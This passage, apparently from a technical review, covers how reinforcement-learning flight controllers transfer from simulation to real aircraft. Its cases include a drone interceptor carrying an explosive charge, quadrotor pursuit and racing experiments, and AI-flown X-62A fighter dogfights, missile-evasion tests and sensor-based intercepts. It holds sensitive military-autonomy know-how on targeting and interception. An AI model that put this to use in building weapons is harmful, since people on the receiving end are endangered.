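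*Air combat maneuver decision-making test based on deep reinforcement learning* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) reports the next test, which had a human opponent. The paper appeared in a Chinese aeronautics journal, which received it in October 2022. According to the South China Morning Post's *AI pilot beats human in landmark real-life dogfight, Chinese military researchers report*, a policy running on an onboard computer flew one small fixed-wing drone, and a human pilot on the ground flew another by remote control. The human moved first, then dived to try to lure the policy's drone into the ground. He next tried a "rolling scissors", a sudden slowing and change of course meant to make a pursuer overshoot. The policy's drone stayed behind his, and the team stopped the fight after about 90 seconds.

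This is weak evidence about how the policy would perform against human pilots, since the article describes a single fight and the human had to fly from the ground. It suggests that the policy could handle at least some manoeuvres by a live opponent in real flight. The team also said that the policy's decision-making did not depend on a particular aircraft's hardware, and the South China Morning Post concluded that it could fly almost any Chinese fighter. Tests on one type of drone can't establish that, and in BVR Sim a frozen policy did badly on the F-22 with an unsuitable inner loop.

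### An interceptor that kept missing

*Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning* gives a much fuller account of moving a policy into real air. The interceptor was a 2.9-kilogram propeller aircraft with a wingspan of 1.7 metres and a camera in its nose. It had to come within 3 metres of its target, close enough for an explosive charge to destroy it. Three programs connected the camera to the controls:

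1. A detector searched each image for the target and drew a box around it.
2. A Kalman filter, which combines noisy measurements with a prediction of how the target is moving, estimated the target's position and velocity.
3. The policy took these estimates, together with the interceptor's own motion, and set the throttle and control surfaces directly, up to fifty times a second. It had no inner loop.

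The second step is difficult because a single camera doesn't measure distance. The filter has to work it out from the target's apparent size, using

distance = 1,108 × wingspan / width in pixels

where 1,108 is the focal length of the camera in pixels. A target with a 1.7-metre wingspan that appears 20 pixels wide is 94 metres away. If the detector draws the box one pixel too narrow, the answer becomes 99 metres. At 100 pixels, the same mistake changes the answer by only 20 centimetres.

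The first flights against a real moving target went badly. The pilot had to get the target into view before handing over to the policy, and the detector had trouble detecting a thin aircraft from behind against a cluttered background. When the interceptor missed, the developers couldn't tell whether it had flown badly or chased the wrong object.

They solved this with virtual targets. They chose a point in the sky, calculated where a 1.7-metre-wide aircraft at that point would appear in the camera image, and gave the resulting bounding box to the Kalman filter. The interceptor still flew in real wind, but the calculated box replaced the detector's output, so detection errors could not affect the flight.

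In six flights against a stationary virtual target, onboard video showed the interceptor passing through the target five times. In the other flight, it turned away about 70 metres short. The developers suspect a bad estimate from the Kalman filter, but they hadn't recorded the filter's output. They then flew eight attempts against a virtual target moving on an oval course at 8 metres per second. The interceptor came within 3 metres four times, and its closest pass was 0.3 metres. It missed twice, by 5.6 and 7.3 metres, and the developers aborted the other two attempts when it steered away from the target. In those two, the filter had probably produced distances far outside the range seen in training.

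Because the targets were virtual, the detector could not have caused any failure, but the filter could have. Giving the policy the target's exact relative position would have tested only its flying.

Finally, the team returned to a real target, which flew a rectangular course while its pilot tried to evade the interceptor. They counted three interceptions in six attempts. In one of the failures, the interceptor chased a bird or another aircraft. The standard for success was looser here, because both pilots took over to prevent a collision and the target's flight recorder had failed. Estimates from video frames put the three closest distances at 3.3, 6.0 and 8.1 metres, though the aircraft probably came closer after those frames. With so few flights, the differences between the success rates of five in six, four in eight and three in six could be due to chance.

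The developers also wrote two conventional guidance programs for comparison. In simulation, the policy beat both in most conditions. But against targets moving at 20 metres per second, which were partly outside its training range, it intercepted 70.2 per cent, while a program that steered at the target intercepted 91.8 per cent. The developers did not fly the conventional programs, so the real flights don't show whether the learned policy performs better than they do outside simulation.

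### Faults outside the flight model

The interceptor's developers also had to fix a timing problem. In early flights, the onboard software gave the policy new flight data only 10 to 20 times a second, compared with 40 to 50 in training. At 10 updates a second, the policy may be reacting to data that are a tenth of a second old, which affects a feedback loop in the same way as a slow sensor. The developers call matching the two rates one of their key insights, but they don't report a controlled comparison.

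The other fault came from an input that gave the policy the time since the start of the engagement, which never exceeded 45 seconds in training. In real flight, the program ran continuously while the pilot switched its control of the aircraft on and off, so the clock reached values outside the training range and the policy behaved unpredictably. The developers removed the clock, which the policy had not needed.

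A third oddity came from the policy itself. It swung the rudder back and forth so hard that the aircraft visibly yawed from side to side, even with its wings level. The developers tested several explanations:

- The swinging might have helped the filter judge distance by giving it different views of the target. But with a perfect simulated camera the distance error almost vanished and the swinging stayed the same.
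- It might have acted as an air brake. But the aircraft flew at about the same speed without it.
- It might have come from the bug in the training simulator that made turning too hard. But taking away the policy's rudder did less harm in the faulty simulator than in the corrected one, the opposite of what this explanation predicts.

The size of the swings depended on the target distance given to the policy. When the developers fed it a false distance, the swings grew or shrank to match. Replacing the policy's rudder commands with a conventional stabiliser hardly changed the interception rate, so the swings apparently served no purpose. The policy behaved the same way in simulation, so the swings were not caused by a sim-to-real gap. Transfer to real flight can preserve a policy's flaws along with its useful behaviour, and on a fighter these swings would spoil the aim of a gun.

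### A duel under motion capture

Unlike the interceptor's target, the evader in *AgilePE* learned as well. The pursuer and evader trained against each other in simulation, and both policies then flew on real quadrotors in an arena 6 metres square and 2 metres high. The pursuer tried to keep the evader within 3 metres and inside a 60-degree field of view, while the evader tried to get out of view. The score was the share of time the pursuer kept the evader in view, and touching the evader did not count as a capture.

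Fixed motion-capture cameras tracked each aircraft and supplied its position 200 times a second, so the test did not cover perception. The software hid an opponent's position when the opponent was outside the field of view. Each policy ran on its own aircraft and gave 60 commands a second for total thrust and rotation rates, which an inner loop converted to motor speeds.

The ten flights totalled almost 15 minutes, and none ended in a crash. The pursuer kept the evader in view 64.1 per cent of the time, compared with 63.8 per cent in matching simulations. The agreement is this close partly by luck, because the score varied so much from flight to flight that the true average could easily be 10 percentage points higher or lower. The team had also tried several policies in preliminary flights before picking this pair.

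Despite this agreement, both aircraft had lower top speeds (the speed each exceeded only 5 per cent of the time) in real flight than in simulation. The pursuer's was 10 per cent lower and the evader's 16 per cent lower. The simulator left out drag, which may explain the difference. Because both aircraft were slower, the contest between them changed little, as theory predicts for an error that affects both sides. One of the evader's tactics, in both simulation and real flight, was to dash towards a wall, reverse and get behind the pursuer before the pursuer could turn.

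These flights changed the physics but kept the same opponent, and the share of time the pursuer kept the evader in view differed from simulation by less than one percentage point. The simulated results suggest that a new opponent would have mattered more. In one training run, the final pursuer kept the final evader in view 91 per cent of the time, but only 54 per cent against an evader from a third of the way through the run. An earlier version of the pursuer had scored 73 per cent against that same evader, so the pursuer had lost some of its earlier ability during training.

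### Measuring the aircraft

All these teams except perhaps the Chinese one, whose methods are less clear, describe how they matched a model to their aircraft or simplified the task until a crude model would do. The interceptor's developers used system identification by least squares. For lift, their model was

C_L = C₀ + C₁α + C₂δ

where C_L is the lift coefficient, α the angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the air) and δ the elevator deflection. A test flight supplies thousands of measurements of C_L, α and δ, and the method finds the three constants that make the total squared error smallest:

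θ = (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀz

Here θ contains the three constants, z lists the measured lift coefficients, and each row of X contains 1, α and δ for one moment of the flight.

The estimates depend on the quality of the measurements. In the first test flight, the team took α from the autopilot's own estimate and got a value of 1.34 for C₁. For the next two flights, it measured α directly with a wind vane mounted on the aircraft and moved each control separately, which gave values of 3.11 and 2.85. Using only the first flight's data would have meant training the policy on a simulated aircraft whose lift rose with α less than half as fast as it should.

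Some values remained uncertain even with the vane. The estimated effect of the rudder on side force was −0.17 in the first flight, +0.13 in the second and −0.22 in the third, so even its direction was unclear. The developers used −0.18 and relied on domain randomisation to cover the uncertainty. They varied the value by 30 per cent, a figure taken from earlier work on quadcopters, but the resulting range of −0.13 to −0.23 doesn't include the second flight's result. A range based on the spread of their own measurements would have been wider for the rudder and narrower for lift.

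The AgilePE team fitted a model to each quadrotor by recording about 50 manually flown trajectories and finding the delays that best matched its responses. *Using Simulation Optimization to Improve Zero-shot Policy Transfer of Quadrotors* (2022) describes a search for the simulator settings that best reproduce real data. Its policies, including one that commanded the motors directly, then flew a real quadrotor without further training.

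### When randomisation helps and when it hurts

Chen, Yu and colleagues (2024) ran the best ablation of these methods in *What Matters in Learning A Zero-Shot Sim-to-Real RL Policy*. They trained policies to fly a tiny quadrotor, the Crazyflie, along a set path, and called their method SimpleFlight. They measured four properties of the aircraft and trained a policy in a simulator set to those values. Then they changed one property at a time in the simulator, trained a new policy for each change, and flew it on the same real aircraft. The table gives the average distance from the path, in centimetres, on a figure of eight flown at up to 1.6 metres per second.

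| Property | Measured value | Measured, varied by 10% | Measured, varied by 30% | Set 30% too high | 30% too high, varied by 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass | 2.8 | 4.1 | 6.6 | Failed | Failed |
| Inertia | 2.8 | 3.6 | 5.3 | 4.1 | 4.6 |
| Motor response time | 2.8 | 4.0 | 5.7 | 3.6 | 4.4 |
| Thrust coefficient | 2.8 | 3.4 | 5.0 | 10.7 | 3.5 |

Randomising a correctly measured value made the policy worse every time, and more randomisation made it worse still. For inertia and motor response, varying the correct value by 30 per cent did more harm than using a value that was wrong by 30 per cent. Randomisation clearly helped in one case, cutting the error from 10.7 to 3.5 centimetres when the simulated thrust was too high.

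Varying the mass during training did not make up for a wrong mass estimate. A 30 per cent variation around a value that is 30 per cent too high runs from 0.91 to 1.69 times the true value. For both mass and thrust, the true value is inside that range, near one end, but only the thrust policy flew successfully. A training range that includes the real aircraft's values therefore does not guarantee success. Small differences in the table may not mean much, because the team flew one policy for each setting and training runs vary.

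Chen and colleagues conclude that engineers should measure what they can and randomise only the sensitive properties they can't measure well, but the results of the next experiment seem to contradict this.

### One network, two quadcopters

Ferede, Blaha and colleagues (2025), in *One Net to Rule Them All*, trained networks to race two quadcopters, one with 3-inch propellers and one with 5-inch propellers, through a seven-gate course. The 5-inch quadcopter had nearly twice the thrust for its weight and more than twice the pitch response. Specialist networks trained on one quadcopter's measured values, randomised by 0, 10, 20 or 30 per cent. A general network trained on ranges wide enough to include both aircraft.

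In simulation, every specialist crashed in at least 99.8 per cent of its runs on the other quadcopter, even after training with 30 per cent randomisation. This happened because the two aircraft's training ranges for thrust did not overlap. The thrust value was 14.3 for the small aircraft and 27.1 for the large one, so with 30 per cent variation the small aircraft's range ended at 18.6 and the large one's began at 19.0. The general network crashed in 5.4 per cent of runs on the small quadcopter and 1.2 per cent on the large one.

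The team then flew the general network on both real quadcopters and each specialist on its own quadcopter. The table shows averages over three 12-second flights, with speeds in metres per second.

| Network | Gates passed, 3-inch | Mean speed, 3-inch | Gates passed, 5-inch | Mean speed, 5-inch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 31.0 | 6.4 | 46.0 | 7.8 |
| Specialist, 30% | 37.0 | 6.4 | 41.7 | 7.0 |
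| Specialist, 20% | 35.3 | 6.5 | 48.3 | 8.1 |
| Specialist, 10% | 38.7 | 7.1 | 46.3 | 8.7 |
| Specialist, 0% | 5.7 | 6.5 | 9.7 | 7.3 |

The general network stayed frozen on two different aircraft, with no inner loop to compensate for the differences between them. It flew about 10 per cent slower than the 10 per cent specialists. It passed almost as many gates as they did on the large quadcopter, but a fifth fewer on the small one. On each aircraft it passed the same number of gates in all three flights, although the battery was nearly empty by the last.

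The specialists without randomisation earned the highest rewards in simulation but performed worst in real flight, where they soon went off course. Simulated scores were therefore a poor basis for choosing a controller.

Chen and colleagues got their best result from exact measurement with no randomisation, but the same approach gave Ferede and colleagues their worst. The level of control probably explains much of this difference. The Crazyflie policy commanded thrust and rates of rotation, and an inner loop drove the motors and corrected many small errors. The racing networks commanded the motors directly, so every error in the motor model affected the aircraft. The racers also reached about 12 metres per second, whereas the Crazyflie's fastest figure of eight needed only 2.5. At higher speeds, aircraft operate closer to their limits, and the effects that a simple model omits matter more.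 This explanation fits the results but is unproven, because no team has repeated the comparison while changing only the level of control.

In both studies, a lot of randomisation made performance worse. The best amount was zero in one and about 10 per cent in the other. The interceptor's developers aimed for 30 per cent and say they don't know whether they needed that much.

A policy might avoid this drawback by identifying its aircraft in flight. Ferede and colleagues tried giving their general network its recent commands, its recent motion and even the true properties of the simulated aircraft. None of these inputs clearly improved its score, which is surprising because a network given its aircraft's thrust should be able to fly it better. The team suggests that longer training or different settings might change the result.

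### Smooth commands and delay

A simulated motor can jump from full thrust to none between one command and the next, and a policy may learn to use this. Real motors can't follow such commands, and the attempt can make the aircraft unstable. The usual remedy is a reward for smoothness. Chen and colleagues used

reward = task reward + 0.4 × e^(−D)

where D is the size of the change from one command to the next. A weight of 0.2 in place of 0.4 let the policy fly more aggressively, and some of its fast flights failed. Higher weights made it too sluggish to follow the path.

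The results depended heavily on what the reward measured. Penalising changes in command gave errors of 1.6, 2.8 and 5.1 centimetres on the slow, normal and fast paths. Penalising jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, worked almost as well on the slow path but failed on the fast one. Cutting off large commands gave an error of 31 centimetres on the fast path. A low-pass filter, which blends each command with the one before, failed at all three speeds, possibly because it also delays the commands.

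A smoothness reward doesn't guarantee smooth flying. The interceptor's reward included a similar penalty, and its rudder still swung from side to side.

Nobody has isolated the effect of modelling delay as clearly. The AgilePE simulator delayed thrust by 45 milliseconds and rotation by 30, and varied both during training. The interceptor's simulator made the throttle lag by 0.4 seconds and delayed the detector's boxes by up to 0.06 seconds. Neither team trained a policy without these delays and flew it for comparison, so their successes don't show how much modelling the delays helped.

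Chen and colleagues came closest to testing the effect of delay when they ran their controller at 50 commands a second instead of 100. Its error on the figures of eight roughly doubled at every speed, and feedback theory predicts a similar increase when the delay doubles. But the error hardly changed on zigzags with sharp corners, perhaps because the aircraft's thrust was the limit there. Halving the command rate also isn't quite the same as doubling the delay, since the radio and motors take as long as before.

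Chen and colleagues, using a different aircraft, had the same problem with a clock input as the interceptor team. A policy that received the elapsed time did worse over ten laps, because the time exceeded the longest in training. An apparently harmless input can thus tie a policy to the length of its training episodes. An engineer can find such inputs before any flight by checking which ones could leave their training range.

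### From a drone to a fighter

The checks on timing, inputs and measurements should work on any aircraft, and some should work better on a fighter because its instruments are more accurate than a model aeroplane's. Virtual targets are even more useful for fighters, because two real ones can't safely practise collisions and near misses. Engineers can also refit the simulator between flights, which the small teams mostly didn't do.

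Models of fighters will need far more work. The interceptor's model used three constants for lift, which is reasonable for a slow aircraft below 120 metres. A fighter's lift and drag change as it approaches the speed of sound, and its mass changes as it burns fuel. An F-16 carries about three tonnes of fuel internally and weighs roughly nine tonnes empty, so its mass varies by about the same proportion as the error that made the Crazyflie fail. However, its computers track the remaining fuel, and a controller could receive that figure.

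Wide randomisation looks less attractive for a fighter than for a racing drone. A quadcopter that flies 10 per cent slower finishes the course a little later, but losing that much performance could decide a fight between similar aircraft. Using a tactical policy with a separate inner loop for each aircraft may avoid some of this loss, because the policy then must handle less variation.

The AgilePE arena provided exact positions, which won't be available in combat. The interceptor had to find its own target, and many of its failures came from the camera, the detector or the filter. A fighter's radar has a much longer range than the interceptor's camera, but an enemy, unlike a bird, will deliberately try to jam or deceive it.

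Learning from failed flights is the hardest part to carry over to larger aircraft. The interceptor's team discovered in the air that its flight data arrived too slowly, a risk it could accept with a small aircraft. With a fighter, engineers would want to find the same fault on the ground, by connecting the real flight computer and data links to the simulator and measuring how old each reading is when the policy receives it.

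## Flights of the X-62A, a full-size fighter

The US Air Force tests AI controllers for fighters in the X-62A, a two-seat F-16 whose computers can change how it responds to its controls. It has been flying since the 1990s and belongs to the Air Force Test Pilot School at Edwards Air Force Base in California. Many reports use its older name, VISTA (Variable In-flight Simulator Test Aircraft). A safety pilot on board can switch the AI off at any time, so engineers can try a controller that might fly badly without expecting to lose the jet.

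### An aircraft that imitates others

AFRL put $15 million into an upgrade that gave the X-62A two new systems. One lets an AI controller send commands to the aircraft. The other makes the aircraft respond to commands as a different aircraft would. This second system uses a model-following algorithm, which calculates how the imitated aircraft would move and then operates the X-62A's controls to match.

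A simplified example of a roll shows the principle. Suppose an aircraft's roll rate p approaches the commanded rate u according to

dp/dt = (u − p)/τ

where τ is the time the aircraft needs to complete about 63 per cent of the change. Let τ be 0.4 seconds for the real jet and τₘ = 0.2 seconds for the aircraft it imitates. If the controller commands a roll rate c, and the imitated aircraft would by now be rolling at pₘ, the algorithm sends the real controls

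u = pₘ + (τ/τₘ)(c − pₘ)

At the start pₘ is zero, so a command of 100 degrees a second becomes 200. The added amount shrinks as the roll builds up, and the slower jet rolls just as the faster one would. But a command of 200 would become 400, and if the real controls can supply only 300, the slower jet can't match the faster one. Model following can make a sluggish jet respond faster, but only within the limits of its airframe.

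The X-62A is an unusually easy test because researchers can give it their own simulation model to imitate. They could train a policy on a model and then have the real jet copy the same model. According to Search, DARPA's controllers worked the stick, rudder and throttle. Controllers at that level should be the most sensitive to errors in control response, and copying the model reduces those errors. It does much the same job as the tuned inner loops that helped frozen policies in BVR Sim. A policy that flies well in the X-62A might therefore fly worse in an ordinary F-16.

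The simulator and aircraft interfaces also matched. According to Johns Hopkins APL's *AI-Piloted Aviation*, the laboratory contributed both the simulation environments for DARPA's programme and the connections to the full-size aircraft. The controllers presumably avoided the mismatched inputs and outputs that make it hard to move a policy between BVR Gym and B-ACE.

Engineers could also use model following to make the test harder. They could load one frozen policy, have the X-62A imitate several aircraft in turn, and see where the policy starts to fail. AFRL has said that the X-62A can imitate both an F-16 and the MQ-20, a jet-powered drone, but nobody has published such an experiment.

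The X-62A tests a controller in real air at fighter speeds, with real instruments, engine and computers, even if the aircraft's responses are forgiving. No simulator is guaranteed to model all of these correctly.

### Real jet, simulated opponents

AI controllers flew the X-62A in simulated combat on 12 flights between 1 and 16 December 2022. AFRL tested BVR controllers from its own programme, and DARPA tested dogfighting controllers from Air Combat Evolution (ACE), which had begun with the AlphaDogfight Trials. The X-62A imitated an F-16, and engineers could swap one controller for another in minutes.

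EpiSci, PhysicsAI, Shield AI and Johns Hopkins APL supplied the dogfighting controllers. DARPA had planned to fly small aircraft first but skipped that phase to save a year or more, according to its *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023). The ground checks were still thorough. Search describes how testing moved from pure simulation to simulation with the real hardware connected, which can expose data delays before take-off.

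The opponents and weapons existed only in software. As with the interceptor's virtual targets, this removed the risk of collision and let the engineers change one aircraft's physics while keeping the opponent the same. Ryan Hefron, ACE's programme manager, said that the team had no major issues but saw "some differences compared to simulation-based results".

A real jet can have a harder fight against a simulated opponent than against a real one. If the simulator overestimates how well an F-16 turns, a simulated F-16 keeps the extra performance but the real one doesn't. According to theory, one-sided errors like this are among the most damaging. If both F-16s were real, the same error would affect both and matter much less.

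A controller that still won such fights would therefore have passed a fairly hard test of its flight dynamics model. But DARPA did not publish the scores or the size of the differences. The flights show that controllers developed in simulation could fly a full-size fighter through combat manoeuvres, but not how much fighting ability the controllers kept.

### Dogfights with a crewed F-16

Over about two weeks in September 2023, AI controllers in the X-62A fought a real F-16 flown by a human pilot. *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) gives the programme's official figures as 21 test flights and more than 100,000 changed lines of flight-critical software. The crews started with defensive manoeuvres, moved on to attacks, and finished with nose-to-nose passes. The two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles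 per hour, a closing speed that would cover that distance in a little over a second.

The safety pilots never had to use their switch during the dogfights. This is good evidence that the AI flew in an orderly way, since the pilots were evidently willing to leave it in control close to another aircraft. The X-62A can also disengage the simulation system automatically when the aircraft crosses set limits, but Kohler doesn't say whether that happened.

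The safety rules also changed the fight. Shield AI's *Autonomy for the World* gives a minimum altitude of 10,000 feet and a minimum separation of 1,000 feet. In the AlphaDogfight simulator, the gun did the most damage at 500 feet and a collision carried no penalty. A controller that had learned to attack from that distance would have broken the separation rule in the real aircraft.

Officials told reporters that the controllers "performed well in general" but withheld the win-loss record for national security reasons, according to Breaking Defense's *In a ‘world first,’ DARPA project demonstrates AI dogfighting in real jet*. Hefron argued that the record would not capture the nuance of the tests. That is a fair point about a research programme, but without the record outsiders can't tell whether the controllers did worse in the air than in simulation.

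There are a few hints about how well the AI fought. Fortune (2024) reported about two dozen similar flights in the months after September 2023, and said that some versions of the AI were already beating human pilots. On 2 May 2024 Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, rode in the front seat during a dogfight. Sandboxx's *The Air Force’s dogfighting AI is already roughly equal in skill* quotes him as later calling it "roughly an even fight" against a pilot with two or three thousand hours of experience, and saying he thought the AI would have done better against a less experienced one. Hatch and Kozaitis's *AF Secretary Kendall experiences VISTA of future flight test at Edwards* mentions only a "simulated threat", which may just mean that a real F-16 played the enemy. It also reports that neither Kendall nor the safety pilot touched the controls.

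Kendall's remark is the more useful of the two hints because he described one fight he saw from inside the cockpit. It suggests that the controller could compete with a good pilot that day. The statement that "some versions" won is harder to interpret. If engineers try many versions, a few will win by luck, and the reports don't give the number of versions tried or how often each one fought.

Shield AI has published the standard its controllers had to meet before live flight. They had to kill the opponent in more than 90 per cent of fights that started from an attacking position, and be killed in fewer than 10 per cent of those that started from a defensive one. Engineers also checked how smoothly the controllers flew, how they used g and how accurately they aimed the gun. The same percentages from the real fights would give a simple measure of the sim-to-real gap, but Shield AI has not released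 them.

### The opponent transmitted its own position

In the AlphaDogfight Trials, the simulator gave each controller exact information about its opponent. In flight, the X-62A got this information from its opponent, a crewed F-16. Engineers attached pods to both aircraft, and a data link passed each aircraft's state to the other. The X-62A's computers then gave the F-16's state to the AI. Hefron described this setup to reporters, according to TWZ's *Next Big Challenge For AI Dogfighting Is Keeping Track Of Enemies*.

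Hefron stressed that the data still contained noise, unlike data in a simulator. At the same briefing James Valpiani, the commandant of the Test Pilot School, described an aircraft that "receives perfect state data". Both descriptions make sense because the data were worse than a simulator's but far better than any an enemy would provide.

The link's delay could have made the opponent's reported position inaccurate. A fighter crossing at 250 metres per second moves 25 metres in a tenth of a second. At a distance of 2,000 feet, that is an error of more than two degrees, enough to put the fighter outside the AlphaDogfight gun's cone. But if each message includes the time and the opponent's velocity, the receiving computer can correct most of the error. Even when the opponent has just begun a 7 g turn, the remaining error after a tenth of a second is about 34 centimetres. Officials have not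 said how old the data were or whether the computers made this correction.

A link may also supply an opponent's attitude, which a radar can't easily measure. An aircraft has to bank before it can turn, so a change in its attitude indicates a turn slightly before its path bends. Human pilots watch for this at close range. If the link transmitted attitude, as state information normally does, the controller had the same warning in exact numbers, even when its opponent was behind it.

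Because a data link supplied the opponent's state, the flights did not test finding and tracking an enemy. A fighter's radar covers only a cone in front of the nose, and in a turning fight the opponent spends much of its time outside that cone. The X-62A had no sensors that could watch in every direction. According to Search, the opponent's state is fewer than 100 numbers, while raw sensor data can run to megabits per second. Another program has to extract the state from the sensor data, and it can lose the target, confuse it with another aircraft or mistake a decoy for it. A policy that has always had a continuous track may behave strangely when the track jumps or disappears.

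Valpiani defended the arrangement as a way to isolate variables, and he was right that this made it a useful experiment. Even with nearly perfect data, he said, the team found "many deviations, many differences from the simulation environments". The link removed most sensor errors, so those differences probably came from the aircraft, its computers or the human opponent. If the X-62A had used its own sensors from the start, the team would have struggled to tell one cause from another, as the interceptor's developers did.

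### Retuning between flights

The engineers revised their controllers during the ACE campaign. Shield AI describes a "fly-fix-fly" process in which it changed its controllers from one sortie to the next. According to AFRL's account of the December 2022 flights, its own team could fly a controller, update it from the flight data and fly the new version within hours. Fortune reports that the programme also fed performance data from real flights back into the simulator for more training.

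The 100,000 changed lines of code, nearly 5,000 per flight, are weak evidence that the policies were retuned. Some of those lines may belong to safety checks, data links or the software that converts commands. A neural network's behaviour depends on its weights, which are numbers learned in training, so engineers could retrain a policy without changing any code. They could also rewrite thousands of lines of the surrounding software without changing the policy.

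In an example from Shield AI, pilots found during early flights that the company's controller closed in too fast for a gun shot. They suggested a rule of thumb that ties closing speed to the distance from the target. Engineers added the rule to the training, and precision and safety improved in the next tests.

Shield AI presents this as a case of simulation and flight failing to match "one-to-one", but the fault may have been in the training rewards rather than the aerodynamics. Even in a simulator with perfect physics, a policy would learn to rush in if the rewards didn't penalize that enough. Test pilots supplied knowledge that was missing from the rewards.

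The campaign as a whole is therefore evidence that controllers can transfer from a simulator after retuning. Within a year, engineers made controllers from a simulator good enough to dogfight a human safely. This may be what matters most to a military customer, since an air force can also retrain its controllers between missions, though not in the middle of a fight against an unfamiliar enemy.

The flight records probably contain some evidence of how well controllers move from simulation to real flight without further changes, because the first flight of each new version tests it in real air before anyone has corrected it. If DARPA published those first results separately, with the simulated prediction for each, outsiders could see how well the uncorrected controllers did and whether the predictions improved over the 21 flights.

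### Dodging simulated missiles

Lockheed Martin and the Test Pilot School tested transfer from the simulator to the aircraft more directly in a project called Have Remy, whose results the company announced in February 2026. The controllers had to evade a simulated missile, so the aircraft could manoeuvre hard without another jet nearby.

The controllers went through three levels of realism:

1. Lockheed trained dozens of them in a fast simulator, in simplified fights with randomised conditions. Lockheed Martin's *Flying Tactical AI From Classroom to Cockpit* (2026) puts the training at billions of simulated missions and says that it took hours.
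2. The best ones moved on to more detailed simulators. At the last stage, student test pilots sat in a simulated F-16 cockpit and watched the manoeuvres that they expected to fly.
3. At least five controllers then flew in the X-62A in autumn 2025, on about half a dozen flights with more than 100 test points between them.

On each flight, the crew took off by hand, chose a controller and a scenario on a tablet, and pressed "go". The AI flew until it escaped the missile, the missile hit it, or the aircraft went outside its safety limits. Then the crew took over and set up the next attempt.

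James Wang, a flight test engineer on the project, told Aerospace America that the team hoped the real aircraft would fall within the range of conditions the controllers had met in training. The quadrotor experiments show that a policy can fail even when its training range includes the real aircraft. Lockheed could use the detailed simulators to reject such policies before flight.

Autonomy Global's *Burning Down the Miracles* reports that the controllers pulled just under 6 g, which it describes as the aircraft's limit, and stayed above a minimum speed without pilot intervention. The simulated F-16s in the AlphaDogfight Trials circled at 9 g, so these controllers may have stayed further from the wing's maximum lift. If so, their feedback had room to correct errors in the model.

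The participants judged the project by whether the controllers flew the real jet as they had flown in simulation. They did not count how many missiles the AI escaped, because escape was impossible in some scenarios. Their test measures transfer better than a win rate would. Wang, the pilot Young Wu and the Lockheed manager Matthew Beard all said the method had worked, and Wu said the crews mostly saw the manoeuvres they expected.

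In one unpleasant exception, the AI turned left by banking right and pushing, where a pilot would have banked left and pulled. The jet made a wide outside turn, and the crew floated in their straps under negative g. Whether this was a failure of transfer depends on what the same controller did in the simulator from the same starting position. If it made the same turn there, the transfer was excellent and the odd tactic came from training, like the small interceptor's rudder swings. Otherwise, the flight exposed a gap between the simulator and the real jet. Aerospace America doesn't report the comparison.

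The flights could not reveal errors in how the missile was simulated, because both the training and the test used simulated missiles. A real missile might turn harder, fly further or stay on target through a manoeuvre that defeated the simulated one. Have Remy tested whether a real F-16 could carry out the evasions, but not whether they would work against a real missile. The AI also didn't have to detect the missile with its own sensors.

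### Correcting a simulator from flight data

During Have Remy, Lockheed's engineers also recreated the AI's in-flight behaviour in the simulator, looked for the cause of any problem, and sent an updated controller to the aircraft. The company calls this "real-to-sim" transfer and says an update took hours. The Aviationist found it unclear whether the project had repeated this cycle several times or moved only once from simulation to flight. Autonomy Global describes updates almost overnight after each batch of flights, which suggests that the cycle was repeated.

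Lockheed has not published its method, but the basic procedure is a form of system identification. Engineers start the simulator from the same point as a real flight, replay the commands from that flight, and adjust the simulator's parameters until the simulated response matches the real one.

Suppose the simulator uses a τ of 0.3 seconds in the earlier roll equation. Under that equation, the lag settles at τ times the commanded roll rate, so when the controller commands a steady 100 degrees a second, the simulated aircraft lags by 30 degrees. If the real aircraft lags by 40 degrees in flight, raising τ to 0.4 seconds removes the difference.

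But a pure delay of 0.1 seconds would also leave the aircraft 10 degrees behind, with τ still at 0.3. The two explanations differ only at the start of the roll, when a delayed aircraft stays still for 0.1 seconds but a sluggish one starts moving immediately. An engineer who looked only at the final bank angle could correct the wrong parameter. The simulator would then reproduce that roll well but mispredict how a controller that makes quick corrections would perform, and delay is especially dangerous for such a controller.

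Reproducing the flights used to correct a simulator is therefore weak evidence that the simulator is accurate. It also needs to predict a flight that was not used in the correction. Retraining a learned policy in the corrected simulator adds a further risk, because the policy may adopt new manoeuvres in which nobody has measured the aircraft's behaviour. Dann and colleagues' method addresses this risk but requires more flights.

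The Air Force, DARPA and the companies have not published numbers for how closely the X-62A's AI flights matched simulation. They have released only descriptions, with Hefron citing "some differences", Valpiani "many deviations", and Lockheed "robust" transfer. Numbers probably exist, because Lockheed says that students gave feedback on algorithms that measure how well a controller repeats its simulated performance in flight. The small AgilePE quadrotors do have a public comparison of this kind.

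### Finding the target with a live sensor

In April 2026 the X-62A began to address the limitation of relying on a data link. In a project called HAVE HEAT, it carried a Legion Pod, an infrared sensor that detects the heat of other aircraft. The pod tracked a real T-38 jet trainer and passed the track to an AI controller, which steered the X-62A into position for an intercept. The controller made 27 intercepts in eight flights, according to Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026). Integration and ground testing took three months.

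This is an advance on the dogfights of 2023 because the AI's information about its target came from a sensor on its own aircraft. Ordinary fighters already carry the Legion Pod. TWZ's *X-62A Toting Infrared Search And Track Pod Used Its AI ‘Brain’* notes that an infrared sensor gives off no signal that could warn a target and that radio jamming doesn't affect it.

Search notes that infrared sensors can lose a target when it doesn't stand out against the sky. A single passive sensor also measures direction much better than distance, as the interceptor's camera did. Lockheed doesn't say how the system estimated distance, how often the track dropped out, or what the controller did when that happened. The pod gave the AI a processed track, so errors in following the target would have arisen before the data reached the policy.

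An intercept is also an easier task than a dogfight, because the pursuer usually starts at a distance and can keep the target in front of its sensor. In a close fight, the target may pass overhead or get behind the pursuer. Lockheed calls the T-38 a live target but doesn't say whether it tried to escape, jam the sensor or use decoys.

The company also doesn't say how many attempts it took to make 27 intercepts. Even if every attempt succeeded and the attempts were independent, a controller that fails one time in ten would have about a 6 per cent chance of 27 successes in a row, so the flights can't rule out a failure rate close to one in ten. If the T-38 flew a similar course each time, the 27 successes would be even weaker evidence of how the controller performs against other targets.

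Kohler reports in *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* that the Air Force plans to add a radar, RTX's PhantomStrike, in the next stage of the upgrade. Radar measures distance directly, so the two sensors together should give a controller a better track than either alone. The training simulator will also have to model each new sensor.

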